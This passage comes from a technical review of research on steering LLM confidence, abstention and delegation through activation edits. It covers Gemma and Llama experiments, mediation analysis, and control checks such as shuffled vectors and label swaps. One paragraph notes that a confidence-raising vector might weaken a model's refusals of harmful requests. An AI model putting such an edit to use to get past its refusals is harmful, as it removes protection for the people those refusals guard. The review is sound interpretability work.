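| "I don't know" | 30 of 82 |
| A score below 5 | 1 of 241 |

The edits succeeded with verbs partly because the researchers chose features that promote "might" and "could". All the stories in this test also called for doubt, so an edit that inserted "might" everywhere would have scored perfectly. The change in "I don't know" answers is better evidence of a more general signal, since the researchers did not use those words to select features. In another test, the model answered questions about whether someone could do something ordinary or odd, such as eating soup from a bucket. Stronger edits kept adding doubt about the odd actions, while the effect on the ordinary ones was small and soon levelled off.

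The scores hardly moved, but the features may still be related to them. Before the edit, the model gave a score of 5 an average probability of 0.95 in the cases it got wrong, and the edit did lower the expected score slightly. The question may also have misled the model. It asks for confidence in the answer to a yes-or-no question without first asking for the answer, so a model that was sure the story didn't settle the answer could reasonably choose 5.

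### Where a confidence rating comes from

A numerical or labelled rating avoids the vagueness of hedging, but a researcher needs to know when the model computes it in order to edit it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two accounts. In the "just-in-time" account, the model works out its confidence from the question and answer only when asked. In the "cached retrieval" account, it evaluates the answer while producing it, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it on request. A stored evaluation would be more useful for controlling an agent, because it could affect later choices even if nobody asked for a rating.

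Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break, then instructions to rate the answer in words on a ten-step scale, and finally a colon where the model gave its rating. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so at the line break the model has processed the answer but not the request for a rating.

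Kumaran and colleagues computed the steering vector as the difference between the mean activations for the 25 correct answers with the highest confidence ratings and the 25 with the lowest. Because all 50 answers were correct, the vector did not capture a contrast between right and wrong answers. They computed a separate vector for each token position and layer, and added it there at 6% or 15% of the activation's usual length. They tested each combination on 200 questions.

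| Token position | Effect of steering on the rating |
|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | None |
| First token of the answer | None |
| Last token of the answer | Clear |
| Line break after the answer | Clear, strongest at layers 21–25 |
| Token right after the line break | None |
| Earlier colon within the rating instructions | None |
| Final colon | Clear, strongest at layers 30–35 |

The control positions matter because a vector added at any earlier token could, in principle, affect the final colon through attention. Moving the edit by one token, from the line break to the token after it, removed the effect. Probes could still read the rating from the activations at that token, so this is another case in which information could be read but editing at the same position did not give control. Kumaran and colleagues set aside the last token of the answer because its activation also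 contains part of the answer's meaning.

The vector is unlikely to come from hedges in the answers. Most answers were only a few tokens long, and GPT-4o-mini found no words such as "maybe" or "probably" in any of them. The reply format also leaves little room for tone, and a version with ratings from 0 to 100 gave similar results.

The second experiment, activation patching, tested whether the line break holds enough information to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer) with averages from other questions, which lowered confidence on 200 highly rated answers to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at one position and one layer while leaving the answer corrupted. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring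 the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, which is unsurprising because the model produces the rating directly from that activation.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break stores the content of the answer or an evaluation of it. They moved the line break's activation from one question to another of similar length. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused much less change, so the activation carries information about confidence that transfers between unrelated questions.

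Finally, they traced the information's route by blocking attention between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control block did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21%, mostly around layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The information apparently passes from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon. In the longer prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no such effect, probably because the information could also travel through the instructions between them.

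The stored signal contains information beyond the model's answer probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

These experiments make it very unlikely that the model starts evaluating its answer only when asked. They are less conclusive about when it does start, because the model was processing a finished answer that it had written earlier under a different prompt. It plausibly evaluates an answer while writing it, but this is an inference. The 24% recovery shows that the line break holds only part of the signal. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but replacing the activation there with an average had no more effect than the same edit at the control position, probably because the model's reasoning text contained the same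 information.

### Matching the report to accuracy

Adding a vector to a model's activations can greatly change the confidence it states without changing what it can do. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of solving a problem, but not to solve it. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% at a steering strength of −0.75 and 99% at +0.75. The model solved the problems in separate, unsteered runs, so steering could not affect its accuracy.

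They then used the vector to improve calibration. A probe on the model's activations before it answered predicted how often it would get each question right. For each question, they chose the dose that would, on average, make the model state this predicted accuracy as its confidence. Expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B.

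Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information they need but fail to use it when reporting their confidence. The probe shows that the information is there, but steering doesn't make the model use it, because the researchers set the steering strength from outside the model. A program could print the probe's estimate next to the answer and get the same benefit. Steering is a sensible way to give users better confidence estimates, but it provides little evidence about what the edited model believes.

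When the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response, steering the rating more strongly reduced the model's accuracy. The button agent also expresses its confidence and chooses a button in one piece of text, so an edit meant to make it sound less sure could make it reason worse.

### Commitment and correctness

Even without any editing of a model's internal representations, its stated confidence may reflect something other than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models, which answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and either let it be sent to a fictitious user or abstained. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Confidence measured from answer probabilities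 showed no such gap on average.

The gap alone proves little, because if a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 50%, its ratings predict the decision perfectly even if they are nothing more than poor estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore used linear regression to remove the part of the ratings that was predictable from answer-probability confidence. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (0.49). Kumaran interprets this remainder as readiness to commit to an answer.

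A simpler explanation also fits the results. The model may form an error-prone estimate of its chance of being right and use it for both the rating and the decision, so that the error affects both. Once the regression removes the evidence about correctness, the remaining error would predict the decision but not correctness. Kumaran argues that leftover noise should predict neither, but this holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. The regression therefore shows that something unrelated to correctness affects both the rating and the decision, and this could be readiness to commit or mistaken confidence.

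Kumaran also looked for the two kinds of confidence in the activations of Gemma 4 31B. One vector was the difference in average activation between the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. The other was the same difference for answer-probability confidence. In layers 31 to 40 their cosine was between 0.35 and 0.48, so they overlapped moderately. The shared part is the average of the two vectors after scaling each to length one. The part specific to stated confidence is

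s − (s · p)p

where s is the stated-confidence vector and p is the answer-probability vector scaled to length one. For example, if p = (1, 0) and s = (0.4, 0.9), the overlap is 0.4 and the specific part is (0, 0.9). The part specific to answer probability comes from the same formula with the roles reversed.

Kumaran steered along the two specific parts, but not the shared one, while the model decided whether to abstain. Steering towards low confidence along the part specific to stated confidence increased abstention. Steering towards high confidence reduced it by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering along the part specific to answer probability also changed abstention, so the decision responds to at least two separate directions.

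The first direction may still contain information about answer probability, because the formula removes only one direction and a quantity can have several. Probe weights and a difference of means, for example, give different directions for the same quantity. Kumaran left Gemma 3 out of this test because its two vectors had a cosine of about 0.80 in the relevant layers, which made the specific parts hard to interpret.

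### What a changed report shows about belief

In a modest, functional sense, a model believes that Button 1 is better if some internal state responds to the scores and influences both what the model says about the buttons and which one it presses. Some evidence supports treating confidence signals as beliefs in this sense, rather than as habits of wording. In Gemma 3, the signal is present before anyone asks for a rating, and it can be moved from one question to another. In Gemma 4, a direction derived from stated confidence affects whether the model keeps its answer.

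The argument against relying on this test is that most edits of this kind would change a model's reports whether or not they changed its beliefs. A vector built from the difference between high and low confidence ratings should shift those ratings if it works at all. When applied at the final colon, it may do so just by making certain labels more likely. Miao and Ungar shifted reported confidence by 76 points on problems the model hadn't attempted. The edit to Qwen3-4B changed the verbs the model used but almost none of its scores. Kumaran warns more generally that a self-report may not track what it appears to be about.

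A changed report is weak evidence of a changed belief unless the report still depends on what the agent has observed. In the button game, a researcher could write two histories, one that makes Button 1 80% likely to be the better button and one that makes it 98% likely. Suppose the unsteered agent reports 99% for both. If the steered agent reports 70% for both, the edit has only lowered the numbers the agent gives. Reports near 80% and 98% would be much stronger evidence that the belief changed, particularly if the researcher applied the edit before asking and switched it off for the reply.

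The agent could also choose between a guaranteed 90 points and a bet that yields 100 if Button 1 is better. An agent that maximizes its average points should take the guaranteed points after the first history and the bet after the second. If its reports changed but it took the bet both times, the edit would have changed only the reports, not the estimate it acts on. No one seems to have run either test with EAST.

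## Testing whether the edit changes the decision to answer or abstain

A model that may decline a question faces a choice much like the one between guaranteed points and a bet. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points, and abstaining (declining to answer) earns nothing. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so the model should answer when

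p > c/(1 + c)

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, and 75% if it loses three times as many. An edit should therefore make the model abstain more often if it lowers the confidence the model acts on, but not if it only makes the model sound less sure.

An agent makes a similar choice when it can hand a task to a person or another model, but the choice also depends on the helper's ability. Lin and colleagues' rule is to hand over when the agent's expected loss exceeds the helper's expected loss plus the loss from asking. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and asking as a loss of 0.1, an agent with a 60% chance of being right should hand over to a helper with a 90% chance, because 0.4 is more than 0.1 + 0.1. An agent with a 30% chance should keep the task if the helper has a 35% chance, because 0.7 is less than 0.65 + 0.1.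 So the agent shouldn't always hand over the tasks it is least sure about. Asking for clarification is closer to exploration, because the agent keeps the task and accepts a loss to get information.

### Four phases of one experiment

The most detailed test of an edit on this decision is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options ranged from a plausible name to "Golden Gate". The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

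| Phase | What the model could do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick one of four answers | Measure confidence before there was any option to abstain |
| 2 | Pick an answer or abstain | See whether that confidence predicted abstention |
| 3 | The same, with steering (Gemma only) | See whether an edit changed abstention |
| 4 | Answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold | See whether a new rule changed abstention |

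In Phase 1, the researchers measured confidence from answer probabilities and rescaled it to match accuracy on a separate 1,000 questions. They also showed each model its answer again and asked for a confidence rating. In the Phase 2 prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry".

| Model | Right, with no option to abstain | Abstained when allowed | Right among those answered | Confidence at which it abstained half the time |
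|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

The accuracies among answered questions are calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives accuracies about 3 points higher for Gemma and about 2 points higher for Qwen, which don't match those counts.

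The last column comes from a logistic regression that predicts abstention from Phase 1 confidence and other properties of the question. GPT-4o's implicit threshold of 77% would fit a penalty for errors about 3.3 times as large as the reward for right answers. Gemma's 38% would fit a penalty only 0.6 times as large as the reward. The change from answering to abstaining is gradual. Near GPT-4o's threshold, a 10-point rise in confidence lowers the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

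The exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on the regression. The paper's fullest regression for GPT-4o gives 77% at average values of the other predictors, but the coefficients from its regression on confidence alone give 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The slope is nearly the same in both. The warning in the prompt also affects how often models abstain, since Kumaran later found that they abstained less with a neutral prompt that left it out.

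Confidence was by far the best predictor of abstention that the researchers tried. They also tested the question's difficulty (how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the answers in different positions), how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, and the question's topic and wording. In GPT-4o, confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any of these. But the regression on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be perfect prediction, so most of the variation in abstention remained unexplained.

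In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Otherwise, the models were to output a 5, which meant both abstaining and asking a better-informed model for advice. All four models asked more often as T rose, and their Phase 1 confidence still predicted when they would ask. However, they did not follow the rule exactly. A model following it would be equally likely to answer or ask when its confidence equalled T. At 80% confidence, DeepSeek reached this point at a threshold of about 76%, but GPT-4o reached it at 46%, so GPT-4o often asked for help when it should have answered under the rule.

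With the original Phase 4 prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until T reached 80. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at T = 100. The Phase 4 result therefore shows that Gemma can apply a threshold when the prompt is worded favourably, but it doesn't show that Gemma usually will.

### Steering Gemma 3 27B

For the edit, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues returned to the Phase 2 prompt. They used separate questions to build the vector and considered only those that Gemma answered correctly. For each of these questions they calculated a margin:

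m = (probability of the most likely answer) − (probability of abstaining)

They took the 75 questions with the highest margins and the 75 with the lowest, then chose 25 from each set so that the four answer positions were about equally common. The vector is the average activation at the last token of the prompt for the high-margin questions, minus the same average for the low-margin ones. In the high-margin group, the average probability was 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma was close to abstaining on many of those questions.

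The researchers then added or subtracted the vector on 500 other questions, one layer at a time, scaling it to between 1.5% and 6% of the activation's usual length. The effect was largest around layer 31, the middle of the network. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest edit towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest edit towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

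This effect on a choice is much clearer than any edit's effect on exploration in Little Alchemy 2. The setting was also simpler, since Gemma had to output a single digit without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers consider it an open question whether such steering works when a model reasons at length and its uncertainty is spread over the whole text.

### Two routes from the vector to the choice

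A model could abstain more often because it has become less confident or because it now requires more confidence before answering. To estimate how much each change contributed, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among measured intermediate steps.

Their measure of changed confidence, the net shift, is the change in the probability of the most likely answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining, both relative to the same question without steering. If steering raises the probability of the most likely answer from 0.37 to 0.45 and lowers the probability of abstaining from 0.25 to 0.20, the net shift is 0.08 − (−0.05) = 0.13.

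To measure how much steering changed the decision rule, they fitted two curves relating abstention to confidence, meaning the probability of the best answer, one without steering and one with it. The vertical distance between the curves is the change in how often Gemma abstains at the same confidence. For example, if Gemma abstained on 30% of questions at a confidence of 0.4 without steering and on 25% with it, the rule would have shifted by 5 percentage points.

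Each route's contribution is the effect of steering on the intermediate step multiplied by the effect of that step on the log-odds of abstaining, both estimated as regression coefficients. For shifted confidence, one unit of steering raised the net shift by 0.11, and a net shift of 1 would change the log-odds by −5.15, so the product is about −0.55. This is 67.1% of steering's total effect of −0.82. For the changed decision rule, the product is −0.22, or 26.2% of the total.

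The effect left over after both routes was −0.32, or 39% of the total, which brings the sum of the three percentages to more than 130%. The sum can exceed 100% because effects in logistic regression don't add linearly. The analysis still suggests that shifted confidence mattered more than the changed rule. Adding the difficulty of each question to the regression barely altered this result, with shifted confidence accounting for 71.0% of the total effect.

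### More right answers and more wrong ones

Steering towards high confidence made Gemma answer far more questions, and its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. At the low-confidence extreme, Gemma answered 33.5 of every 100 questions and got 19.8 right (33.5 × 0.592). At the high-confidence extreme, it answered 93.0 and got 49.9 right.

| Per 100 questions | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
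|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong answers | 13.7 | 43.1 |
| Abstentions | 66.5 | 7.0 |
| Points if an error costs 0.5 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Points if an error costs 1 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Points if an error costs 3 | −21.2 | −79.2 |

The high-confidence setting adds about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones. That is a clear gain if wrong answers do little harm, and a serious loss if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm and the good are equal, the two extreme settings score almost the same. Gemma without steering would then score about 10 points, based on its 41.6 right and 31.2 wrong answers per 100 on the full set of questions, but its difference from either extreme is small enough to be due to chance.

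Steering can make the model cautious without making its remaining answers reliable. In the cautious setting, Gemma's answers are right 59.2% of the time, so answering is better than abstaining only if the penalty for an error is less than 1.45 times the reward for a right answer. With the heaviest penalty, even this setting does worse than never answering, which scores zero.

The edit did a poor job of filtering out wrong answers while keeping right ones. If Gemma would give the same answers at both extremes whenever it answered, then moving from the high-confidence setting to the low one kept 40% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. The signal the edit acts on may not allow much better filtering, because Gemma's answer-probability confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.63 on these questions, and its stated confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.53,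 close to guessing.

### Confidence or a push towards abstaining

The researchers built the vector by contrasting Gemma's activations on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with its activations on questions where it had almost no preference. They recorded these activations at the token where Gemma was about to output either an answer's number or a 5 for abstaining. A vector from that point might simply make the digit 5 more or less likely. It would then change how often Gemma abstains without affecting how it decides, and we would learn little about whether confidence drives the choice.

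The group averages suggest that the contrast is more about whether Gemma has a clear favourite than about the digit 5. Between the low-margin and high-margin questions, the probability of abstaining falls from 0.27 to 0.12 (a 56% drop), and the combined probability of the three other answers falls from 0.44 to 0.24 (45%). If the contrast were mainly about the digit 5, the other answers should have lost much less. But these are Gemma's probabilities on the questions used to build the vector, and adding the vector elsewhere may not reproduce the same pattern.

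The mediation analysis cannot settle the matter, because the net shift is so close to the outcome. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained whenever the margin was below zero. From the definitions,

margin with steering = margin without steering + net shift

Any edit that changes Gemma's decision must therefore do so through the net shift, whatever it does inside the model. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.35, abstaining has 0.40, and the other three answers have 0.25 in total. If an edit moves 0.20 from abstaining to the other three answers, Gemma picks the best answer, even though that answer's probability is still 0.35. The analysis would record a net shift of 0.20 and count it as a change in confidence. The estimated share is below 100% at least partly because the regression leaves out the margin without steering, which varies by question.

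The measure of the decision rule has a similar weakness. The researchers fitted its curves to the same abstentions they wanted to explain, and the curves leave out the probability of abstaining. In the example, Gemma abstained before the edit and answered after it at the same confidence of 0.35, so the same event would also count as a change of rule. The split between 67.1% and 26.2% therefore describes how the output probabilities moved, but it is only weak evidence of which internal quantity the vector changed.

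Kumaran, Daw and colleagues chose Phase 2 activations because, they argue, a steering vector should come from the context in which it will be used, and only Phase 2 involves using confidence to decide whether to abstain. But their best answer to the objection is the evidence from Phase 1, where abstaining was not an option and so its probability could not confound the results.

In all four models, Phase 1 confidence predicted which questions the model would later decline. In Gemma, a rise of 0.1 in answer-probability confidence was associated with 43% lower odds of abstaining, after adjusting for difficulty. Adding stated confidence, which came from a separate run, to a regression that already included answer-probability confidence improved the prediction in every model. The decision to abstain is therefore related to something that exists before the model is offered the choice and that also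 affects what it reports about its answer.

In the supplement, the researchers extended this to activations from Gemma's Phase 1 prompts at the last token before the answer, the same position as the steering edit. A linear probe there explained 58% of the variation in answer-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Probes at the end of the question, before Gemma had processed the answer options, could explain neither. The Phase 1 activations also predicted abstention in Phase 2, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers had removed what both confidence measures could predict. So the information relevant to abstention was present early, but much of it was not confidence as either measure captures it, and the researchers do not know what it is.

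All of this is evidence that an early signal predicts abstention, but it doesn't show that the vector changes that signal. The researchers' treatment of Phase 4 adds to this problem. When GPT-4o had a threshold to follow, abstention had a correlation of −0.91 with its confidence in the real answers, measured in that same phase, and only 0.11 with the threshold. With Phase 1 confidence, the correlations were −0.69 for confidence and 0.63 for the threshold. The researchers concluded that confidence measured during the decision already reflected the decision, so they used Phase 1 confidence instead. The same reasoning applies to the Phase 2 margins used to build the steering vector.

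### A vector built before the choice exists

The obvious remedy is to build the vector from activations computed before the model can abstain. Kumaran built the vector this way for an edit to Gemma 4 31B that changed how often the model withheld its answers. The activations came from the position just after the model's answer, before the prompt about abstaining, so the probability of abstaining was not used to build the vector.

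This largely resolves the objection to how the first vector was constructed. Although the model is different, a direction derived from confidence alone affected a later choice. The effect is unlikely to come from a push towards one particular output, because the model computed those activations before it saw the options to send or withhold its answer.

It remains doubtful that the direction represents the chance of being right. A probe on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer predicted its later decision to answer or abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, but a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' weights were almost at right angles (cosine −0.01). The questions also formed two separate clusters along the decision probe's direction instead of a smooth range. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma 4 later abstained.

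The model was therefore already in one of two fairly distinct states before anyone mentioned abstaining, one for answers it would give and one for answers it would withhold. This fits Kumaran's account of readiness to commit, though a sceptic could call it just a tendency to abstain. The two descriptions are closer than they seem, because both predict that the edit will change what the model does without improving its judgement about which answers are right. Gemma 3's poor filtering fits this prediction.

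A tendency to withhold answers might be even more general. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) built separate directions for three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, a gap in the model's knowledge and a conflict with human values, as in a harmful request. Each direction came from comparing prompts that shared a template and differed only in the reason for abstaining. Steering in the middle layers changed abstention in all three cases, and a direction built for one reason also affected abstention for the others, so the directions share a component.

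This suggests testing the Gemma 3 vector by adding it while the model processes harmful requests that it normally refuses. A vector that changed only confidence in factual answers, such as who won an award, should not affect these refusals. If the high-confidence setting made Gemma comply, that would mean the vector reduces abstention in general. An operator who used it to make an agent hesitate less could then accidentally weaken the agent's refusals.

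The prompt can also block the effect of an edit. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, steering Qwen3-VL-8B towards abstention raised its abstention rate from 11% to 54% with a prompt that guided the model, but only from 0% to 1% with the standard prompt. Vectors built with the standard prompt worked nearly as well when the researchers applied them under the guided one, so the vectors did not cause the weak result. Gemma's lack of response to the first Phase 4 prompt also suggests that a prompt can block an edit. An agent may have the relevant internal signal and still never ask for help if its instructions discourage asking.

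### From abstaining to seeking help

If a direction represents uncertainty and not just one output, it should work in tasks that share no wording or response format with the task used to find it. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, tested this. The researchers found directions in the residual stream that tracked how evenly the model spread its probability over the answers to factual multiple-choice questions. They then tested whether these directions were also related to the model's stated confidence and to delegation, the choice to leave a question to someone else.

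*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes the Delegate Game, a common way to test delegation. The model first sees a record of how a teammate did on similar questions. It can then answer each new question or let the teammate answer, and the aim is to get as many right answers as possible for the team. Nobody asks how confident it is, so it has to rely on some signal of its own to decide well.

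In Llama-3.3-70B, the directions transferred to other sets of questions, to stated confidence and to delegation, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. This is good evidence against the narrowest reading of the Gemma 3 result, because the directions came from uncertainty among ordinary answers, with no abstain option in the contrast, and still influenced a choice in another format. However, the directions also came to promote words related to abstaining, so steering could have worked partly by making the words of the delegating response more likely.

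Removing the directions had weaker and more selective effects than adding them. The model may have other copies of the information, or it may normally rely on something else that the added vector imitates. The researchers conclude that the directions can influence delegation but are not uniquely necessary for it.

Other work also suggests that models have more than one uncertainty signal. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found several directions that predicted whether an answer was correct, usually most accurately in the middle layers. A direction that transfers from factual questions to delegation may therefore miss the kind of uncertainty that matters in another task, such as not knowing what an untried button does.

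Training can strengthen the connection between uncertainty and the decision to answer or abstain. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama-3.1-8B only on whether to answer or delegate. Afterwards, the model's stated confidence also matched its uncertainty about the answers more closely. The training labels contained no confidence ratings, so delegation and confidence reports probably draw on some of the same information. Editing the relevant directions changed the confidence reports but left the accuracy of the answers mostly intact, which is useful if the aim is to adjust when a model seeks help without making its answers worse.

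An intervention can change how often a model seeks help without improving when it does so. *Nudgeability* (2026) measured the two separately, using inserted text instead of edited activations. The researchers stopped models partway through their reasoning, added a sentence expressing either confidence or doubt, and let them continue. Models delegated more often after the sentence of doubt in all 18 combinations of open-weight model and task, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But only 42% of the changed decisions matched whether the model could solve the problem alone, compared with 40% expected from picking the same number of decisions at random.

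Steering studies should report the same figure. For an agent that can call for help, the researcher would first let it attempt every task alone, then steer it and measure what share of the additional requests are for tasks it had failed. If that share is no higher than the agent's overall failure rate, requesting help at random would work as well as the edit.

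## Ruling out other explanations of an effect

If an edit makes the button agent spread its presses more evenly, it may have made the agent less sure which button is better. It may also have disrupted the model so badly that its choices became erratic, pushed it towards one button's label, or made its internal state resemble that of an early round. Any of these could raise action entropy, but a tester can tell them apart with a series of checks, starting with the ones that take the least effort.

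### Random, shuffled and unrelated vectors

The tester first replaces the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. If entropy rises just as much, the effect did not depend on the steering vector's direction. Ji and colleagues found that random vectors produced about three quarters of their reduction in confident errors on one set of questions.

Rahn and colleagues ran a closely related check. They shuffled the entries of the EAST vector, which changed its direction but preserved its length and the average and spread of its entries. The shuffled vector did not change action entropy. They took this as evidence that EAST works through a special direction related to uncertainty about decisions.

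The result shows that the direction matters, but not that it represents uncertainty. Mixtral's activations have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space this large are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A shuffled vector therefore has almost no component along any particular direction the model uses. It would have no effect even if EAST worked by pushing the agent towards Button 2, or back towards round 3.

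Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a vector that passed this kind of check but did not do what it seemed to do. They studied models that rarely or never recognised contradictions, such as the claim that Alice is married to Alice when the premise is that she is married to Bob. One vector appeared to correct this, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. Further tests indicated that, at the strength they used, the vector mostly pushed the model towards the label "contradiction".

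Yuan and Vlachos also built a vector after randomly reassigning which examples counted as successes and which as failures, and it still flipped the model's answers. A random split should leave only a small difference between the two groups' averages. But they rescaled their vectors to a standard length, which could have amplified a small accidental difference along the direction that separates the labels to full strength.

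The same idea gives a stricter control for EAST. The tester would shuffle the entropies among the rounds of each game, rebuild the vector and scale it to the length of the original, then repeat this several times. These vectors would come from real differences between activations but have no systematic link to entropy.

The next control is to steer the agent along a direction that represents an unrelated concept, such as sycophancy. This tests whether strong steering along any meaningful direction disrupts the agent's behavior. Rahn and colleagues report no such test.

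Even a vector that passes all these checks may not have a single meaning. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that adding a small vector v changes a model's output scores by roughly Jv, where the matrix J holds the sensitivity of each score to each entry of the activation. If later layers ignore a direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v, and the tester cannot tell from behaviour alone which of the two vectors is the "real" one.

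In tests on five traits, such as formality and politeness, adding random directions at right angles to the steering vectors changed two models' outputs by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Each vector was also built in two ways, and in one case the two versions had a cosine of −0.54 but gave outputs only 0.19 standard deviations apart. These experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra, because a small random addition should have little effect on a model's outputs anyway, and two vectors will also give similar outputs if neither has much effect.

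### Reversing the vector and raising the dose

If adding a vector makes the agent less sure, subtracting it should make the agent commit sooner. The tester has to check this on early rounds, because once an agent has committed, its entropy can hardly fall further. If entropy rises in both directions, the vector is probably just disturbing the model. The Llama 2 sycophancy vector would have failed this check, because it made the sycophantic answer less likely whether it was added or subtracted. Passing the check doesn't rule out a push towards a label or towards early rounds, since those effects also reverse when the vector's sign changes.

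A dose sweep tests whether the model's output is breaking down. The tester raises the dose in steps and records the entropy and the share of valid outputs at each step. EAST passes this test because entropy rose well before the share of valid outputs fell.

A model can keep the right format after it has stopped using its history. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered models on yes-or-no questions at doses from −10 to 10. At large doses the answers drifted towards 50/50, even when the prompt contained many examples that all pointed one way. In a two-button game, a model in that state would look like an ideal explorer as long as it still named a valid button. The sweep should therefore include histories in which one button is clearly better, to check that the agent still presses it most of the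 time.

### Swapping labels and order

A vector can also act on the letter that labels an answer instead of the answer's meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by building a vector, freezing it and changing only the answer format. In their main dataset, a model judges whether behaviour in a social setting is taboo, normal or expected. They built each vector from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters.

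A vector meant to push the model from "taboo" to "expected" should favour whichever letter now means "expected" if it controls the judgement, but should still favour C if it controls the letter. The table gives the average change in log odds across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. A change of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100.

| What A, B and C mean in the test | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the original meaning |
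|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in construction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The vector pushed towards the letter in every arrangement. It clearly pushed towards the meaning only in two arrangements where one meaning had kept its letter. In the last two rows, where every meaning had moved to a new letter, it pushed slightly away from the intended judgement. We therefore can't tell from the large gain in the first row whether the vector controls the letter or the meaning.

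Gao and colleagues next varied the order of the rows on the page and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, giving 108 combinations. In all four models, the effect depended more on a label's place in its sequence (C, Z and 3 are all third) than on its row. It also depended more on the label than on the meaning in three models, but the reverse was true in Qwen2.5-7B. On a second dataset of moral judgements, the vectors' effect depended more on meaning than on label under all five reassignments. Dependence on labels is common enough to test for, but it does not affect every vector.

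Most of the vector contributed almost nothing to this effect. The researchers isolated the part that lies along the directions to which the letters' scores are most sensitive. This part made up only 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but on its own it kept 96.3% of the push towards the letter, while the rest kept 1.0%. Removing the sensitive part did not make the vector's effect depend any more on meaning.

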